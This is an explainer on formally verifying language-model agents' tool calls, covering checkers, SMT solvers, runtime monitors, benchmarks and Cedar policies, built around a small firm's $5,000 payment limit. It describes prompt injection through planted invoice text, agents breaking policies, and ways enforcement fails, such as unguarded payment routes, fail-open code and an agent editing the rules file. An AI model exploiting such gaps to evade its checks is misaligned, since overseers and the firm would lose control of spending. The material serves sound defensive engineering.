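# Formal verification of language-model agents' outputs against user-specified constraints

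## Agents, tool calls and formal rules

Formal verification means proving by logic that a system satisfies a precisely stated property. Engineers have long used it in aircraft, self-driving cars and medical devices, where a failure could kill someone (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2024, *The Fusion of Large Language Models and Formal Methods for Trustworthy AI*). In the last few years researchers have applied the same methods to agents, which are language models that call software tools to do things like book flights, issue refunds and pay bills, often over many steps. The aim here is narrower than in an aircraft, because a separate program checks, before any money moves, whether the rules allow the one payment or booking that the model proposes.

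Suppose a small firm's agent has a tool called transfer(to, amount, currency). The owner types, "Pay this week's supplier invoices. Don't spend more than $5,000." The three unpaid invoices are for $1,800, $2,000 and $1,900.

### What a tool call looks like

The model never touches the bank. It produces a tool call, a structured request to run a named tool with given parameters, and other software carries the request out. The format is much the same everywhere. In Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of a common standard for connecting models to software, a server publishes each tool with a name, a description and a schema of the parameters it expects. The firm's tool would look roughly like this:

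```json
{
  "name": "transfer",
  "description": "Send money to a supplier",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "to":       { "type": "string" },
      "amount":   { "type": "number" },
      "currency": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["to", "amount", "currency"]
  }
}
```

To pay the first invoice, the agent fills in the blanks:

```json
{
  "name": "transfer",
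  "arguments": { "to": "Supplier A", "amount": 1800, "currency": "USD" }
}
```

Verifying an agent's tool calls is feasible because their arguments are in named fields. It is easier to check the number 1800 in a field called "amount" against a rule than to check a paragraph of prose. The schema for a payment tool is itself a simple formal rule, which lets the server reject a call that has no recipient or whose amount is not a number. But this schema accepts both $1,800 and $1.8 million, so the spending limit has to be set elsewhere.

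The rule also has to cover more than one call. Each of the three invoices is under the $5,000 limit, but together they total $5,700. A rule that checks each transfer separately passes all three, and the firm ends up $700 over. Model Context Protocol has no session, so a server cannot rely on the connection to relate one call to the next, and whoever wants a running total must keep it. Any two of the invoices fit under the limit, but the owner never said which one should wait.

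### Why a rule in the prompt does not bind

Developers usually give an agent a policy, meaning the set of rules for which tool calls are allowed, by pasting it into the prompt. Winston, Winston and Just (2026), in *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, point out that this only influences the model. The model may well follow the rules, but nothing blocks a call that breaks them. Other text the model reads can also conflict with the policy. For example, an agent that processes invoices may read one in which the sender has inserted an instruction to pay a different account, an attack called prompt injection.

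Agents can break rules even when the rules are in their prompt. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, ran a 26-billion-parameter open-weight model as an airline's customer-service agent with the airline's policy in its prompt. Of the 353 tool calls that changed something, 234 (66.3%) broke a clause of the policy. The figure falls to 36.8% under a more lenient reading of the clause about customer confirmation. Winston and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on the same airline tasks and found that roughly half of such calls were invalid.

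In *CCTU*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models that were state of the art in early 2026 on 200 tasks with explicit constraints, such as a cap on the number of tool calls. The models violated constraints in over half of the cases, and none completed more than 20% of the tasks while keeping to every constraint. These numbers are a poor guide to how often a current frontier model would exceed a cap on tool calls, because some of the constraints concern the length or format of the final answer and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. A better model presumably exceeds the cap less often, but an owner who wants the cap to hold on every run still needs something outside the model to enforce it.

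Developers often leave out checks on a model's output even where they would be easy to add. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 40 popular open-source agent systems, totalling 13.4 million lines of code, and found 496 call sites, where the program sends a request to a language model and acts on the reply. Nearly half of the outputs at these sites steer the program or run as code, and 73% of those take effect without a person seeing them. The study classifies each constraint by how strongly the program enforces it. A "prompt-only" constraint is a request that the program never verifies, so it fails whenever the model errs or planted text misleads it. For a "code-checked" constraint, the program tests the reply, so only a bug in the test can let a violation through. The model cannot violate a "capability-bound" constraint because it was never given the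 tool it would need to do so.

Programs enforced 78% of the 5,017 constraints in one of the two stronger ways, but 67% of the constraints on the request itself were prompt-only. Code could hardly enforce some of these, since it can't test whether a model has reasoned carefully. But 268 of the prompt-only constraints, spread over 27 systems, were of kinds that code can always check, such as the maximum length of a list or the exact set of permitted names. For example, the prompt in TradingAgents, a system for analysing stocks, specifies at most eight market indicators with exact names. Code could enforce this by counting the indicators and looking up their names, but the system's code checks only that the reply contains a tool call.

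The count of 268 constraints is fairly reliable because it includes only constraints the developers had written, and so doesn't depend on anyone's view of what they should have written. Language models extracted the constraints, and two human reviewers checked a sample from every system and almost always agreed. Results may differ for closed commercial agents.

Weng and colleagues also derived what each call site should guarantee without looking at the code, a step that relies more on judgement. By that standard, 82% of call sites had code checks both before and after the call, but only 5.3% met all their constraints. Most checks concerned form, such as whether a reply parses. Checks that a value lies in an allowed range or list, the kind a spending cap needs, appeared 114 times, compared with 557 for code that only tidies the reply. The researchers triggered 38 of the resulting flaws at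 runtime, and in all 38 cases a small patch enforcing the missing constraint in code stopped the original exploit.

### Checkers, facts and solvers

The alternative to asking the model is to use a checker, a program outside the model that allows or blocks each tool call. The checker applies a formal policy, which is a set of rules that a machine can evaluate. For example, the line `amount <= 5000` is a complete but crude formal policy. The owner's sentence about $5,000 is a written policy, which someone must translate into a formal one before a checker can apply it.

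A person could do the checker's job. Model Context Protocol recommends that someone always be able to refuse a tool call, which is good advice for three invoices a week but works less well for three hundred. In Winston and colleagues' design, the checker intercepts each planned call. If it blocks one, the agent gets an explanation of which rules conflict and may revise its plan up to three times before control returns to the user.

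The checker can seldom decide on a call from its parameters alone. It needs the amount already spent to apply a weekly total, and the list of suppliers to apply "approved suppliers only". The checker does not verify these facts, so it matters a great deal who can supply them. Yu and colleagues admit facts only from real tool results and the user's own messages. An agent following a planted instruction may assert that the owner approved a transfer, but that assertion is not admitted as a fact. Many facts come from the trace, the recorded sequence of tool calls and results in one run. A rule about totals therefore applies to the trace, which in the firm's case shows $3,800 spent after two payments.

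For a single cap the checker needs one comparison. When rules interact, or some values are still unknown, several systems use an SMT solver (the letters stand for "satisfiability modulo theories"). This is a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic statements can all be true together. The one Winston and colleagues use is *Z3*, which is free and comes from Microsoft Research. Give it two statements:

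```
amount = 1800
amount > 5000
```

The solver returns "unsat" (unsatisfiable), meaning that no value of `amount` makes both lines true, so this transfer cannot exceed the cap. Without the first line, the solver returns "sat" and a value that fits, such as 5,001. A concrete case like this, where the desired property fails, is called a counterexample.

The meaning of "unsat" depends on what the solver is asked, which can confuse people. The second line above describes a violation, so "unsat" means the call does not violate the policy. Winston and colleagues instead ask the solver whether the call is compatible with the policy, so "sat" allows the call and "unsat" blocks it. The two methods give the same decision when every value is filled in, but they can differ when a value is missing.

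A checker can also work without a solver. In *NOMOS*, every rule names a condition from a fixed list, ordinary code evaluates the condition, and a decision takes microseconds.

The checkers described here verify individual outputs rather than the model itself. Verifying the model would require proving that no prompt could ever lead it to emit a transfer above the spending cap. Enforcing the cap doesn't require that proof, because it is enough to check each transfer. However, checking one output doesn't establish whether the next will comply. Nor does it establish that the agent is doing its job, since an agent that makes no payments satisfies any spending cap.

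### Where error enters

Between what the owner wants and the decision on a call lie three steps, and each can go wrong by itself.

The user's intent, including what she left unsaid, first has to become a written policy. She may have meant $5,000 as the total for the week or as a warning against any single large payment, and she may or may not have added up the invoices. She certainly wants the money to reach real suppliers, though she didn't say so. A solver can't help at this stage because nothing formal exists yet.

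A person or a language model then translates the written policy into a formal one. The rule `amount <= 5000` seems to match the written policy, but because it checks each call separately, it allows calls that together pay out $5,700. Real translations contain similar errors. One that Winston and colleagues generated by machine allowed airline cancellations within 24 hours of booking but did not forbid later ones.

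Finally, the checker applies the formal policy to a call, and the decision can be wrong even when the rule is right. Under the rule `spent + amount <= 5000`, this can happen if "spent" omits a payment that hasn't cleared, or if the amount is in a different currency from the limit. In Winston and colleagues' system, a language model extracts the values from the conversation before the solver receives them, so the solver can reason correctly from a misread value. The checker's own code can also fail. Weng and colleagues describe an optional policy enforcer in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, that uses a model to judge whether a tool call complies with a security policy. Five of the code's six return paths allow the call, including those for an empty reply and a failed request.

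A proof covers only the last of these steps, and even there it assumes that the facts it is given are correct. A solver can prove that a call satisfies a rule, but checking that the rule captures what the owner wanted is a separate and usually harder task.

### Two test suites

Two public test suites recur in this literature, and the airline figures above come from one of them. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) makes the agent a customer-service representative for a shop, an airline or a phone company. The agent must follow a written policy while dealing with a simulated customer. Software scores the 279 tasks largely by the final state of the database. Papers usually report results as pass^k, the chance that k independent trials of a task all succeed, averaged over the tasks.

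The measure comes from the suite's predecessor, *τ-bench* (2024), and is harsher than it looks. If an agent succeeds in c of n trials of a task, the estimate for that task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of n. An agent that succeeds in six trials out of eight scores 75% at k = 1 and only 15/70, about 21%, at k = 4. The similar-looking pass@k, common in tests of code generation, asks for at least one success in k trials, and there the same agent scores 100% at k = 4. That is a sensible measure when someone can throw away the bad attempts. Nobody can throw away a wrong refund. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, adds a caution: pass^k is a probability of future success only if the trials are independent and the set-up stays fixed, so a score for one model version says little about its replacement.

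The other suite, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), tests agents that someone is trying to misdirect. It contains 97 ordinary tasks set in a simulated office, Slack workspace, travel agency and bank. The first release combines these tasks with instructions planted in the emails, files and web pages that the agent reads, making 629 attack cases. Fixed code then inspects the simulated accounts and inboxes to measure the share of tasks the agent solves without an attack, the share it solves under attack without harmful side effects, and the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal.

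## What a passed check proves and what it assumes

A checker's guarantee fits into a short theorem. Let P be the formal policy, read as a yes-or-no condition on a tool call c and the facts F that hold when the call runs. For the firm's weekly limit, P(F, c) is `spent + amount <= 5000`. The theorem is that, whatever the model outputs, every call c that runs satisfies P(F, c). It rests on four premises:

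1. Every call that runs has first passed the checker.
2. The facts the checker uses are true when the call runs.
3. The evaluator, the code that computes whether P holds, is correct. If it answers "allow", then P holds for the facts and the call it received.
4. The call that runs is the call the checker examined.

To prove this, suppose some call c ran. By premise 1, the checker had allowed a call c′ based on facts F′, and by premise 3, P(F′, c′) is true. Premise 4 gives c′ = c and premise 2 gives F′ = F, so P(F, c) is true.

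This argument doesn't depend on the model's behavior, so the limit holds even if the model misreads the task or follows a planted instruction. In *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, Metere (2026) treats the model as an adversary and assumes only that other software can intercept each of its tool calls before the call runs. In *SEVerA*, Banerjee, Xu and colleagues (2026) prove a version of the theorem for every setting of the model's internal parameters. Their result therefore still holds after retraining, whereas developers have to measure a benchmark score again each time they retrain the model.

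P comes from outside the theorem. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) assume that P captures what the user intended. If the firm's P is `amount <= 5000`, the theorem still holds when $5,700 leaves the account.

### How each premise can fail

The first premise fails when the agent has a second way to pay. The checker may guard `transfer` while the agent also has a browser logged in to the bank. Schneider warned in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that a program may have many ways to send a message, some well hidden, and that a rule about sending has to cover them all. A newer version of this problem comes from "skills", the packages of written instructions and scripts that many agents load. A script can contact the bank without producing a tool call of its own, so Metere analyses the scripts separately before the agent may use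 them.

False facts are probably the most likely cause of a bad payment. Suppose the firm has paid the $1,800 invoice and the agent submits the other two transfers at the same moment. The checker reads `spent = 1800` both times, computes totals of $3,800 and $3,700, and allows both transfers. To prevent this, the checker has to add each payment to `spent` in the same step that approves it. Palumbo and colleagues guard against a related error by making their checker wait to decide on a call until its record includes every earlier event that may have influenced that call.

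An evaluator can contain ordinary bugs. If its code compares amounts as text, "12000" comes before "5000" because 1 comes before 5, so a $12,000 payment passes a $5,000 limit. Simple rules help prevent such errors. Banerjee and colleagues allow only conditions that a program can compute, joined by "and", "or" and "not", and they prove that their evaluator then returns the right answer on every input. The proof assumes that the functions inside the conditions work. The developers of Cedar, an open-source policy language, have also proved properties of its evaluator. A correct evaluator doesn't help if the agent can edit the file that holds the limit, so Schneider requires that the monitored program be unable to write to the monitor's rules or memory.

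The fourth premise is that the bank receives the same call the checker approved, but software often changes a call on its way there. For example, the checker approves a transfer to "Supplier A", and someone alters the address book before the payment code looks up the account number. Or the connection drops, the payment code sends the approved transfer again, and the bank pays twice. The firm therefore needs each payment to match its own approval. The checker should also see the final account number in the form the bank will receive.

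### What a rule can guarantee about a parameter

The more information the checker needs to apply a rule about a parameter, the more that rule depends on the premise about facts. The table lists the kinds of rule from least to most demanding.

| What the rule fixes | Example for `transfer` | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Form | the amount is a number | the call |
| Range | the amount is above 0 and at most 5,000 | the call and a fixed limit |
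| Relation to other data | the amount equals that supplier's open invoice | the firm's accounts |
| History | this payment plus earlier ones is at most 5,000 | the trace |
| Origin | the account number came from the supplier register, not from an email | provenance, the record of which inputs a value came from or was influenced by |

Schema-constrained generation, a kind of constrained decoding, lets developers enforce an output's form, and even a fixed range for a value, while the model is still writing. A language model writes one token (a short piece of text) at a time, each time assigning a probability to every possible next token. The decoder, the code that picks the token, rules out those that could not lead to a valid output. After `"amount":`, for example, it allows digits but not letters, so the model cannot write "about two thousand".

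Banerjee and colleagues list the limits of the technique. It can enforce a grammar and some simple checks on types and names, but a grammar contains no information about the firm's accounts. The technique also requires access to the decoder, so customers of a closed model depend on whatever version the provider offers. It can make answers worse, because ruling out tokens distorts the model's choices and a strict format from the first token leaves no room to reason in text before answering. A method called CRANE allows such reasoning and constrains the rest of the output. It still produced invalid expressions 2.1% of the time on a set of school mathematics problems, because it guarantees only that the text so far could be continued into a valid expression, and an output that stops early can be malformed even though every token in it was allowed.

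Checking a value's origin relies on the most assumptions because the value doesn't show where it came from. The same account number may appear in both the supplier register and a fraudulent email, and the checker can tell which source the agent used only from a record of what the agent had read. If that record doesn't link the number to the email, the rule can't take the email into account.

Some questions fit in none of these rows, such as whether the firm should have bought from Supplier A at all. No fact in the checker's database settles that. A rule could require three quotes before a purchase, but the lowest quote may still be a bad deal.

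Free text is a similar problem, and it is easy to overlook because it is inside calls that are otherwise well checked. Metere argues that a strict interface limits how much an attacker can leak through an agent. If a skill has declared n capabilities (permissions such as reading files or using the network), the checker's result for a call is one of those n or a refusal, so it carries at most log₂(n + 1) bits, or about 3.5 bits for ten capabilities. But this limit counts only which capability the call uses. The tool also receives the call's arguments, and the memo line of a bank transfer could contain a password. A developer can have a classifier read the memo, but then the third premise holds only when the classifier is right.

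### What a monitor can enforce

A checker that can only block also has a limit that better facts would not remove. Schneider's paper concerns any monitor that watches a program step by step and halts it before a forbidden step. Such a monitor sees a single run, so the policy has to judge each run on its own. It can't see the future either, so it must stop a run as soon as the steps so far break the policy, even if later steps might have put things right. It follows that the monitor can enforce only what computer scientists call safety properties. Write σ for a run, σ[..i] for its first i steps and Γ for the set of acceptable runs. Then Γ is a safety property if

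σ ∉ Γ ⇒ there is an i such that, for every continuation τ, σ[..i]τ ∉ Γ.

In words, every unacceptable run goes wrong at some definite step, and nothing that happens afterwards can repair it.

The $5,000 limit is a safety property, since no later event can undo the firm's having overspent. Rules about approved suppliers or what must come before a payment are safety properties too. Basin et al. (2012) include access rules that depend on a run's history among the policies that Schneider's monitors can enforce. "Every invoice eventually gets paid" is not a safety property, because however long an invoice has waited, the agent could still pay it tomorrow. There is therefore no step at which the checker could intervene, and halting the agent would only guarantee that the invoice stays unpaid.

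Schneider gives the example of a seller who, once a customer has paid, may do nothing except deliver the service. A monitor can enforce that rule, but the seller can comply by doing nothing at all. Metere finds the same limitation with agents, since his three methods leave the model free to refuse to act.

Adding a deadline doesn't solve the problem. "Pay by Friday" is a safety property, because the failure is final once Friday ends, but the checker can't enforce it by stopping the agent, since time keeps passing. Schneider makes this point about a rule that nobody may wait more than a set time for a resource. A monitor can enforce the rule by halting the program if time is counted in program steps, but not if it is counted in seconds. The owner who wants her suppliers paid on time needs a reminder or a person as well as the checker.

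A policy must be checked against each run on its own, so it cannot exactly express rules about the flow of information. Whether a secret influenced an email depends on what the agent would have written in other runs, where the secret was different. A monitor can enforce only a stricter rule, such as a ban on sending anything after reading a secret file. Rules about where data came from have the same problem and will sometimes block a harmless call.

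Schneider also showed that two monitors working together enforce both of their policies, so the firm can put its spending limit and its supplier list in separate checkers and require both checks to pass.

Monitors can enforce more policies if they can do more than halt a program. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies monitors that can suppress a program's actions and insert others. Such a monitor can hold back each action while making it appear to have been carried out, then release the whole batch once the sequence is acceptable. One of the paper's examples is the policy that a program which does anything must eventually perform an audit. This is not a safety property, because a run without an audit can always be corrected by adding one. The monitor enforces it by holding back every action until the audit has taken place.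 For the firm, that would mean queuing all three transfers until the bookkeeper has signed off on the batch. If she never signs, no money moves and the policy still holds, so even this monitor doesn't ensure that the suppliers get paid.

The method works only for actions that the monitor can hold back. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of an email that the program needs a reply to. The monitor can't simulate sending it, because the reply has to come from outside. The same is true of a bank transfer if the agent needs the bank's confirmation before its next step. The monitor also can't safely delay an action whose effect depends on when it happens, such as a payment at today's exchange rate.

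### Block, sample again or repair

When a call fails the check, the simplest response is to block it and let the agent try again, as Winston and colleagues do. This prevents forbidden actions but may leave the task unfinished.

Banerjee and colleagues' system instead always returns something that complies. A developer, or a language model that writes the agent's code, attaches a condition to each request to the model. The system then runs this loop:

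```
repeat up to 5 times:
    y = model(prompt + errors)
    if check(y) passes: return y
    errors = the conditions that y failed
return fallback()
```

The fallback is a small, ordinary program with no model in it. Before anyone uses the agent, the verifier for Dafny, a programming language with built-in support for proofs, must prove that the fallback meets the condition on every input. Anything the loop returns therefore meets the condition, because it either passed the check, which is correct, or came from the fallback. This theorem assumes that the functions supplied by the user behave as described and, because the agent runs in Python, that the translation from Dafny preserves what the verifier proved.

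A fallback that complies can still be useless. For the school mathematics problems it returns the expression "0", which is valid and gets none of the answers right. In customer service it hands the customer to a human. Banerjee and colleagues tested the system on the airline and retail tasks of *τ²-Bench* with Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model:

| | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Policy violations, model alone | 68.4% | 76.3% |
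| Policy violations, full system | 0% | 0% |
| Tasks solved, model alone | 13.2% | 11.3% |
| Tasks solved, full system | 52.6% | 53.6% |
| Fallback used | 21.6% | 15.6% |
| Tasks solved by the fallback alone | 5.4% | 5.2% |

Zero violations are expected, since the same formal policy both filters the calls and defines a violation. The success rates are more informative. Nearly half of the tasks failed even though the agent broke no rules. Much of the improvement over the bare model came from the system's automated search for a better agent program. Without the policy, that search already solved 44.7% of airline and 49.4% of retail tasks, though with violations in 25.5% and 10.3% of conversations. Enforcing the policy raised those success rates by about eight and four percentage points. The test had roughly 40 airline tasks, so eight points is about three tasks, and the safe conclusion is that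 enforcement did not make the agent less useful here.

On a separate test, in which the model had to add proof annotations to programs, telling it which conditions it had failed raised the success rate from 88.8% to 97.0% and cut use of the fallback from 9.1% to 5.1%.

The third response is to repair the call by changing its parameters to values that comply. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Akarlar, 2025) describes a pricing agent called Chimera that works this way. Each week GPT-4o proposes a price and an advertising budget for a simulated online shop, and a component called the Guardian enforces the limits. The price may fall by at most 40% or rise by at most 50% in a week, may not exceed $150 and must leave a minimum margin over cost. If the model proposes a 60% rise, the Guardian reduces it to 50%. It then lowers the price to the maximum if it is too high, and finally raises it to the minimum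 if it is too low.

Akarlar described this repair rule in TLA+, a language for modelling a system as states and the steps between them, and ran a model checker, which explores every state the model can reach. The checker examined 174,268,417 states, 7,639,419 of them distinct, and found no violation.

That result is narrower than the number of states makes it seem. The model allows only four price moves (−50%, 0%, +20% and +60%) and six advertising budgets over 52 weeks, so most of the states are combinations of the same 24 weekly choices. A proposed price rise of 35%, for example, is never checked. For a rule this simple, a few lines of algebra would cover every possible number. The choice of properties is a more important limit. Akarlar lists four: the minimum margin, the maximum price, the cap on advertising and the cap on its weekly increase. The 50% limit on price rises is not among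 them, and the repair rule can break it. Suppose the shop's costs jump, so that a product priced at $30 now has a minimum price of $60. The Guardian first cuts the rise to 50%, which gives $45, and its last step then raises the price to $60. All four properties still hold, even though the price has risen by 100%.

A repaired action can also follow every rule and still give a poor result. When Akarlar told the agent to pursue sales volume, GPT-4o alone lost $99,000 over the simulated year. With the Guardian repairing its actions, it broke no rules and made $658,000. The full system, which adds a model that forecasts each action's effect on profit and customer trust, made about $1.5 million. GPT-4o kept proposing deep discounts, and the Guardian kept raising the price to the lowest one allowed, which is rarely the best. Under a neutral instruction the gap was much smaller, with $1.69 million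 for the Guardian alone and $1.89 million for the full system. Akarlar wrote the simulator, and the full system also had a different prompt, so the exact amounts mean little. But they fit a plausible pattern, in which repair gives good results when the model's proposals are roughly right and much worse ones when they aren't.

Ligatti and colleagues require that everything a monitor outputs obey the policy, and that the monitor preserve the meaning of runs that already obey it. When a run violates the policy, the monitor may output anything that obeys it, even something unlike what the user wanted, because the monitor can check only the policy.

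Repairing a payment to fit a limit can cause harm. After the first two invoices, the firm has $1,200 left under its limit, and the third invoice is for $1,900. A repair rule would pay $1,200, which respects the limit but leaves the supplier $700 short, and the firm's books no longer match the invoice. The harm is greater if the agent misreads $1,800 as $18,000 at the start of the week. Blocking the call would expose the mistake, whereas clipping it to $5,000 overpays the supplier by $3,200 and uses up the whole budget. Repairing the recipient's name is worse still, because the approved supplier whose name is closest to a misspelt one may be a different company.

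Repair makes sense when a nearby value works nearly as well, as with an advertising budget. But an invoice has one right amount and one right recipient. If the firm added a rule that the payment must equal the open invoice, the checker could not repair the transfer by reducing the payment, because no smaller amount would comply. For the third invoice, the checker should block the transfer and ask the owner.

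## Writing a limit on a single call

Cedar is an open-source language for rules about who may do what. Amazon Web Services (AWS) developed it for ordinary software, where a typical rule lets a document's owner edit it. In March 2026, AWS released a service that applies Cedar rules to agents' tool calls (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026).

The checker here is a gateway, a server between the agent and its tools that forwards a call only if the rules allow it. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues for a central gateway partly because checks scattered through the code of many tools are hard to audit. The gateway must also be set to enforce its rules. In chaosreload's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy 实战* (2026), a developer's test of the service, a $2,000 refund went through despite a $1,000 limit when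 the gateway was set only to log its decisions.

### The rule

A Cedar rule can mention only what its schema defines, and AgentCore generates the schema from the tools' own definitions. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, each tool becomes an action, and its parameters appear under `context.input`. A parameter that the tool declares as an "integer" becomes a whole number, and one declared as a "number" becomes a decimal. The firm's `transfer` tool declares `amount` as a "number". Suppose for now that the firm changes this to "integer" and counts in whole dollars, as AWS does for refunds in AWS's *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore*. The limit then looks like this:

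```
permit(
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"PaymentTarget___transfer",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<gateway id>"
) when {
  context.input.amount <= 5000
};
```

The principal is whoever makes the request. The rule puts no condition on the principal, so it covers every caller. The next two lines restrict the rule to one tool on one gateway, and the `when` clause sets the limit.

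Cedar has two kinds of rule, `permit` and `forbid`. Cedar's documentation gives the procedure for combining them:

1. If any forbid rule is true for the request, deny it.
2. Otherwise, if any permit rule is true for it, allow it.
3. Otherwise, deny it.

The last step is to deny by default, which means the gateway denies any call that no rule permits. For a transfer of $1,800 or $5,000, the condition is true and no forbid rule exists, so the gateway allows the call. At $5,001 the condition is false, so no rule permits the call and the gateway denies it, even without a forbid rule.

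The firm could instead permit all transfers and add a rule that forbids those with `context.input.amount > 5000`. The two versions make the same decisions for ordinary amounts, but they differ when someone changes the rules or when a rule fails to evaluate.

If a colleague later adds a rule that permits every transfer, it cancels a limit written as a permit rule, since a transfer needs only one permit rule to apply. It can't cancel a limit written as a forbid rule, because forbid rules take precedence. In Chaosreload's tests, one rule permitted refunds under $1,000 and another forbade refunds of $500 or more. A refund of $499.99 passed and one of $750 did not.

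The permit version handles errors more safely because Cedar skips any rule whose evaluation fails. If it skips a permit rule, the gateway denies the call, but if it skips a forbid rule, a payment that the rule should have stopped may go through. Cedar's documentation warns that this can happen when arithmetic exceeds the language's largest whole number, about 9.2 quintillion. For example, a firm might convert dollars to cents inside a forbid rule, as in `context.input.amount * 100 > 500000`. An amount of 100 quadrillion dollars would then overflow, Cedar would skip the rule, and the broad permit rule would let the call through. No bank would carry out that transfer, but a checker still shouldn't approve it.

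Cedar's designers considered denying every request whenever any rule fails, but rejected the idea because an application that works with 100 rules could refuse everything after someone adds a faulty 101st. Cedar's response lists the errors, so software that calls Cedar directly can overrule an approval if any rule failed, as One Cloud Please also suggests. For a payment limit, the safest arrangement is probably to put the condition in the permit rule and repeat it in a forbid rule as protection against later edits.

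### "Under" or "up to"

The owner said not to spend more than $5,000, so a payment of exactly $5,000 is allowed and the rule needs `<=`. If she had said "under $5,000", it would need `<`.

An example in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, as it stood in April 2026, contains a mismatch between the requirement and the rule. The requirement limits refunds to "$500 or less", but the Cedar rule below it tests `context.input.amount < 500`, and the next sentence describes the rule as allowing refunds of less than $500. An agent under this rule could not refund a customer who is owed exactly $500. AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* uses the same test for the wording "less than $500", where it is correct. AWS's blog post on the choice of Cedar correctly explains that the test always denies refunds over $500, but the test also denies a refund of exactly $500.

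This mistake causes the rule to refuse a refund it should allow, which a human can fix. It is just as easy to write a rule that allows a refund it should refuse. If the requirement were "under $500", a rule that forbids amounts above 500 would allow a refund of exactly $500.

Testing a rule at its limit shows whether it uses `<` or `<=`. AWS's tutorial sets a limit of under $1,000 and tests it with $500 and $2,000, but a rule with `<=` instead of `<` would pass both tests. Chaosreload tested a similar rule with $999.99 and $1,000 and got one approval and one refusal.

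### Units, currency and fees

Supplier invoices often include cents, and a tool that takes whole dollars can't pay $1,899.50. The firm can go back to decimals and write the condition as `context.input.amount.lessThanOrEqual(decimal("5000.00"))`. When chaosreload tested a decimal parameter in March 2026, 500.0 passed but 500 caused an evaluation error, because the gateway read 500 as a whole number and Cedar does not mix decimals with whole numbers. The firm's original tool call, with `"amount": 1800`, would have caused the same error.

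Counting in cents avoids decimals. A $5,000 limit becomes 500,000, and whoever changes the tool must also change the rule. If the tool counts cents but the rule still allows 5,000, the agent can pay at most $50. If the rule allows 500,000 but the tool still counts dollars, the agent can pay $500,000. Cedar's validator accepts both mismatches because dollars and cents are both whole numbers.

The currency matters just as much, because £5,000 is worth more than $5,000 and ¥5,000 far less. The firm's tool has a currency parameter, so the rule can require `context.input.currency == "USD"` or set a separate limit for each currency. A rule can't test a parameter that the tool lacks. An example transfer tool in AWS's documentation takes two accounts and a whole-number amount, with no currency, so the tool's own code has to define what the number means.

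The tool's storage format for the amount can also make a limit impossible to write. AgentCore's own format for money, described in AWS's *Amount*, stores the value as text beside a currency code. If a payment tool used that format, a Cedar rule couldn't compare the value with 5,000 as a number. Cedar can convert text to a decimal, but its validator accepts the conversion only for text written in the rule itself, not for text that arrives in a call.

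Tax and fees make a limit harder to enforce, because the amount that leaves the account may differ from the amount in the call. A bank that charges $25 for a wire takes $5,025 for a $5,000 transfer. A purchasing tool may be called with a price of $4,800, and the shop then adds 8% sales tax for a total of $5,184. The gateway decides before the tool runs, so it cannot use a fee that appears only in the bank's reply. If the fee is a parameter, the rule can test `amount + fee`, but the model fills in that parameter and may get it wrong. The firm could also lower the limit to $4,975 to allow for the wire fee, or have the tool take the total as a parameter and refuse to charge more.

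### Negative and missing amounts

A rule that limits a payment to less than $5,000 should also require an amount above zero, because a negative amount would pass the limit. Chaosreload sent a refund of minus $100 to a rule that allowed amounts under $1,000, and the gateway approved it. Some payment software would reject a negative transfer, but some might try to collect the money from the supplier. A negative payment would also reduce a running total, which would allow more spending under a limit on that total.

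A missing amount is harmless if the tool's definition marks the parameter as required, as the firm's does. It is more dangerous if the tool treats a missing amount as "pay the balance in full". For an optional parameter, Cedar's validator requires the policy writer to check that the value is present before using it. AWS's *Common policy patterns* shows this check, written as `context.input has` followed by the parameter's name. The policy writer still has to decide what happens when the amount is absent, and a spending limit should deny the call.

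With the amount in cents, the rule is now:

```
permit(
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"PaymentTarget___transfer",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<gateway id>"
) when {
  context.input.currency == "USD" &&
  context.input.amount > 0 &&
  context.input.amount <= 500000
};
```

### Which tools can spend money

This rule limits only `transfer`. If `transfer` is the only tool that any rule permits, deny by default blocks the rest. AgentCore also leaves a tool out of the list it gives the agent if the rules would deny every call to it. But a useful agent needs more than one tool, and each new permit rule may open another way to spend. Tools that issue refunds or renew subscriptions spend money too. A single call that sets up a standing order of $4,000 a week would pass a $5,000 limit, and the payments would continue indefinitely.

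Someone at the firm has to check whether a call to each tool on the list can cost money, now or later, and which parameter determines how much. The tools' names are a poor guide to this. No analysis of the Cedar rules can determine it either, because the schema specifies that `amount` is a whole number but not that calling the tool moves money.

### What Cedar's designers proved

The gateway relies on Cedar's evaluator to decide correctly. In *Cedar*, Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) modeled the evaluator in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. They proved that Cedar always denies a request if a forbid rule is true for it or if no permit rule is. For speed, Cedar evaluates only the rules relevant to a request, and they proved that none of the rules it skips could have been true for that request. They also proved that if a rule passes validation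 against the schema and the request fits the schema, the rule will never fail because of a mismatched type or a missing parameter, though it can still fail because of overflow.

The proofs do not cover the production code, which is written in a different language, Rust. To check that the two versions agree, the team runs randomly generated rules, data and requests through both. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) calls this combination of proof and testing a verification-guided approach. By 2024, the testing had found nearly two dozen bugs, and work on the proofs had found several more. The firm therefore has a proof that Cedar's design is sound and strong test evidence that the code follows the design.

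### Comparing two policies

Cedar's other major strength is that a program can compare two policies over every possible request. A symbolic compiler translates each policy into logical formulas with the parameters as unknowns. An SMT solver then looks for a request that one policy allows and the other denies.

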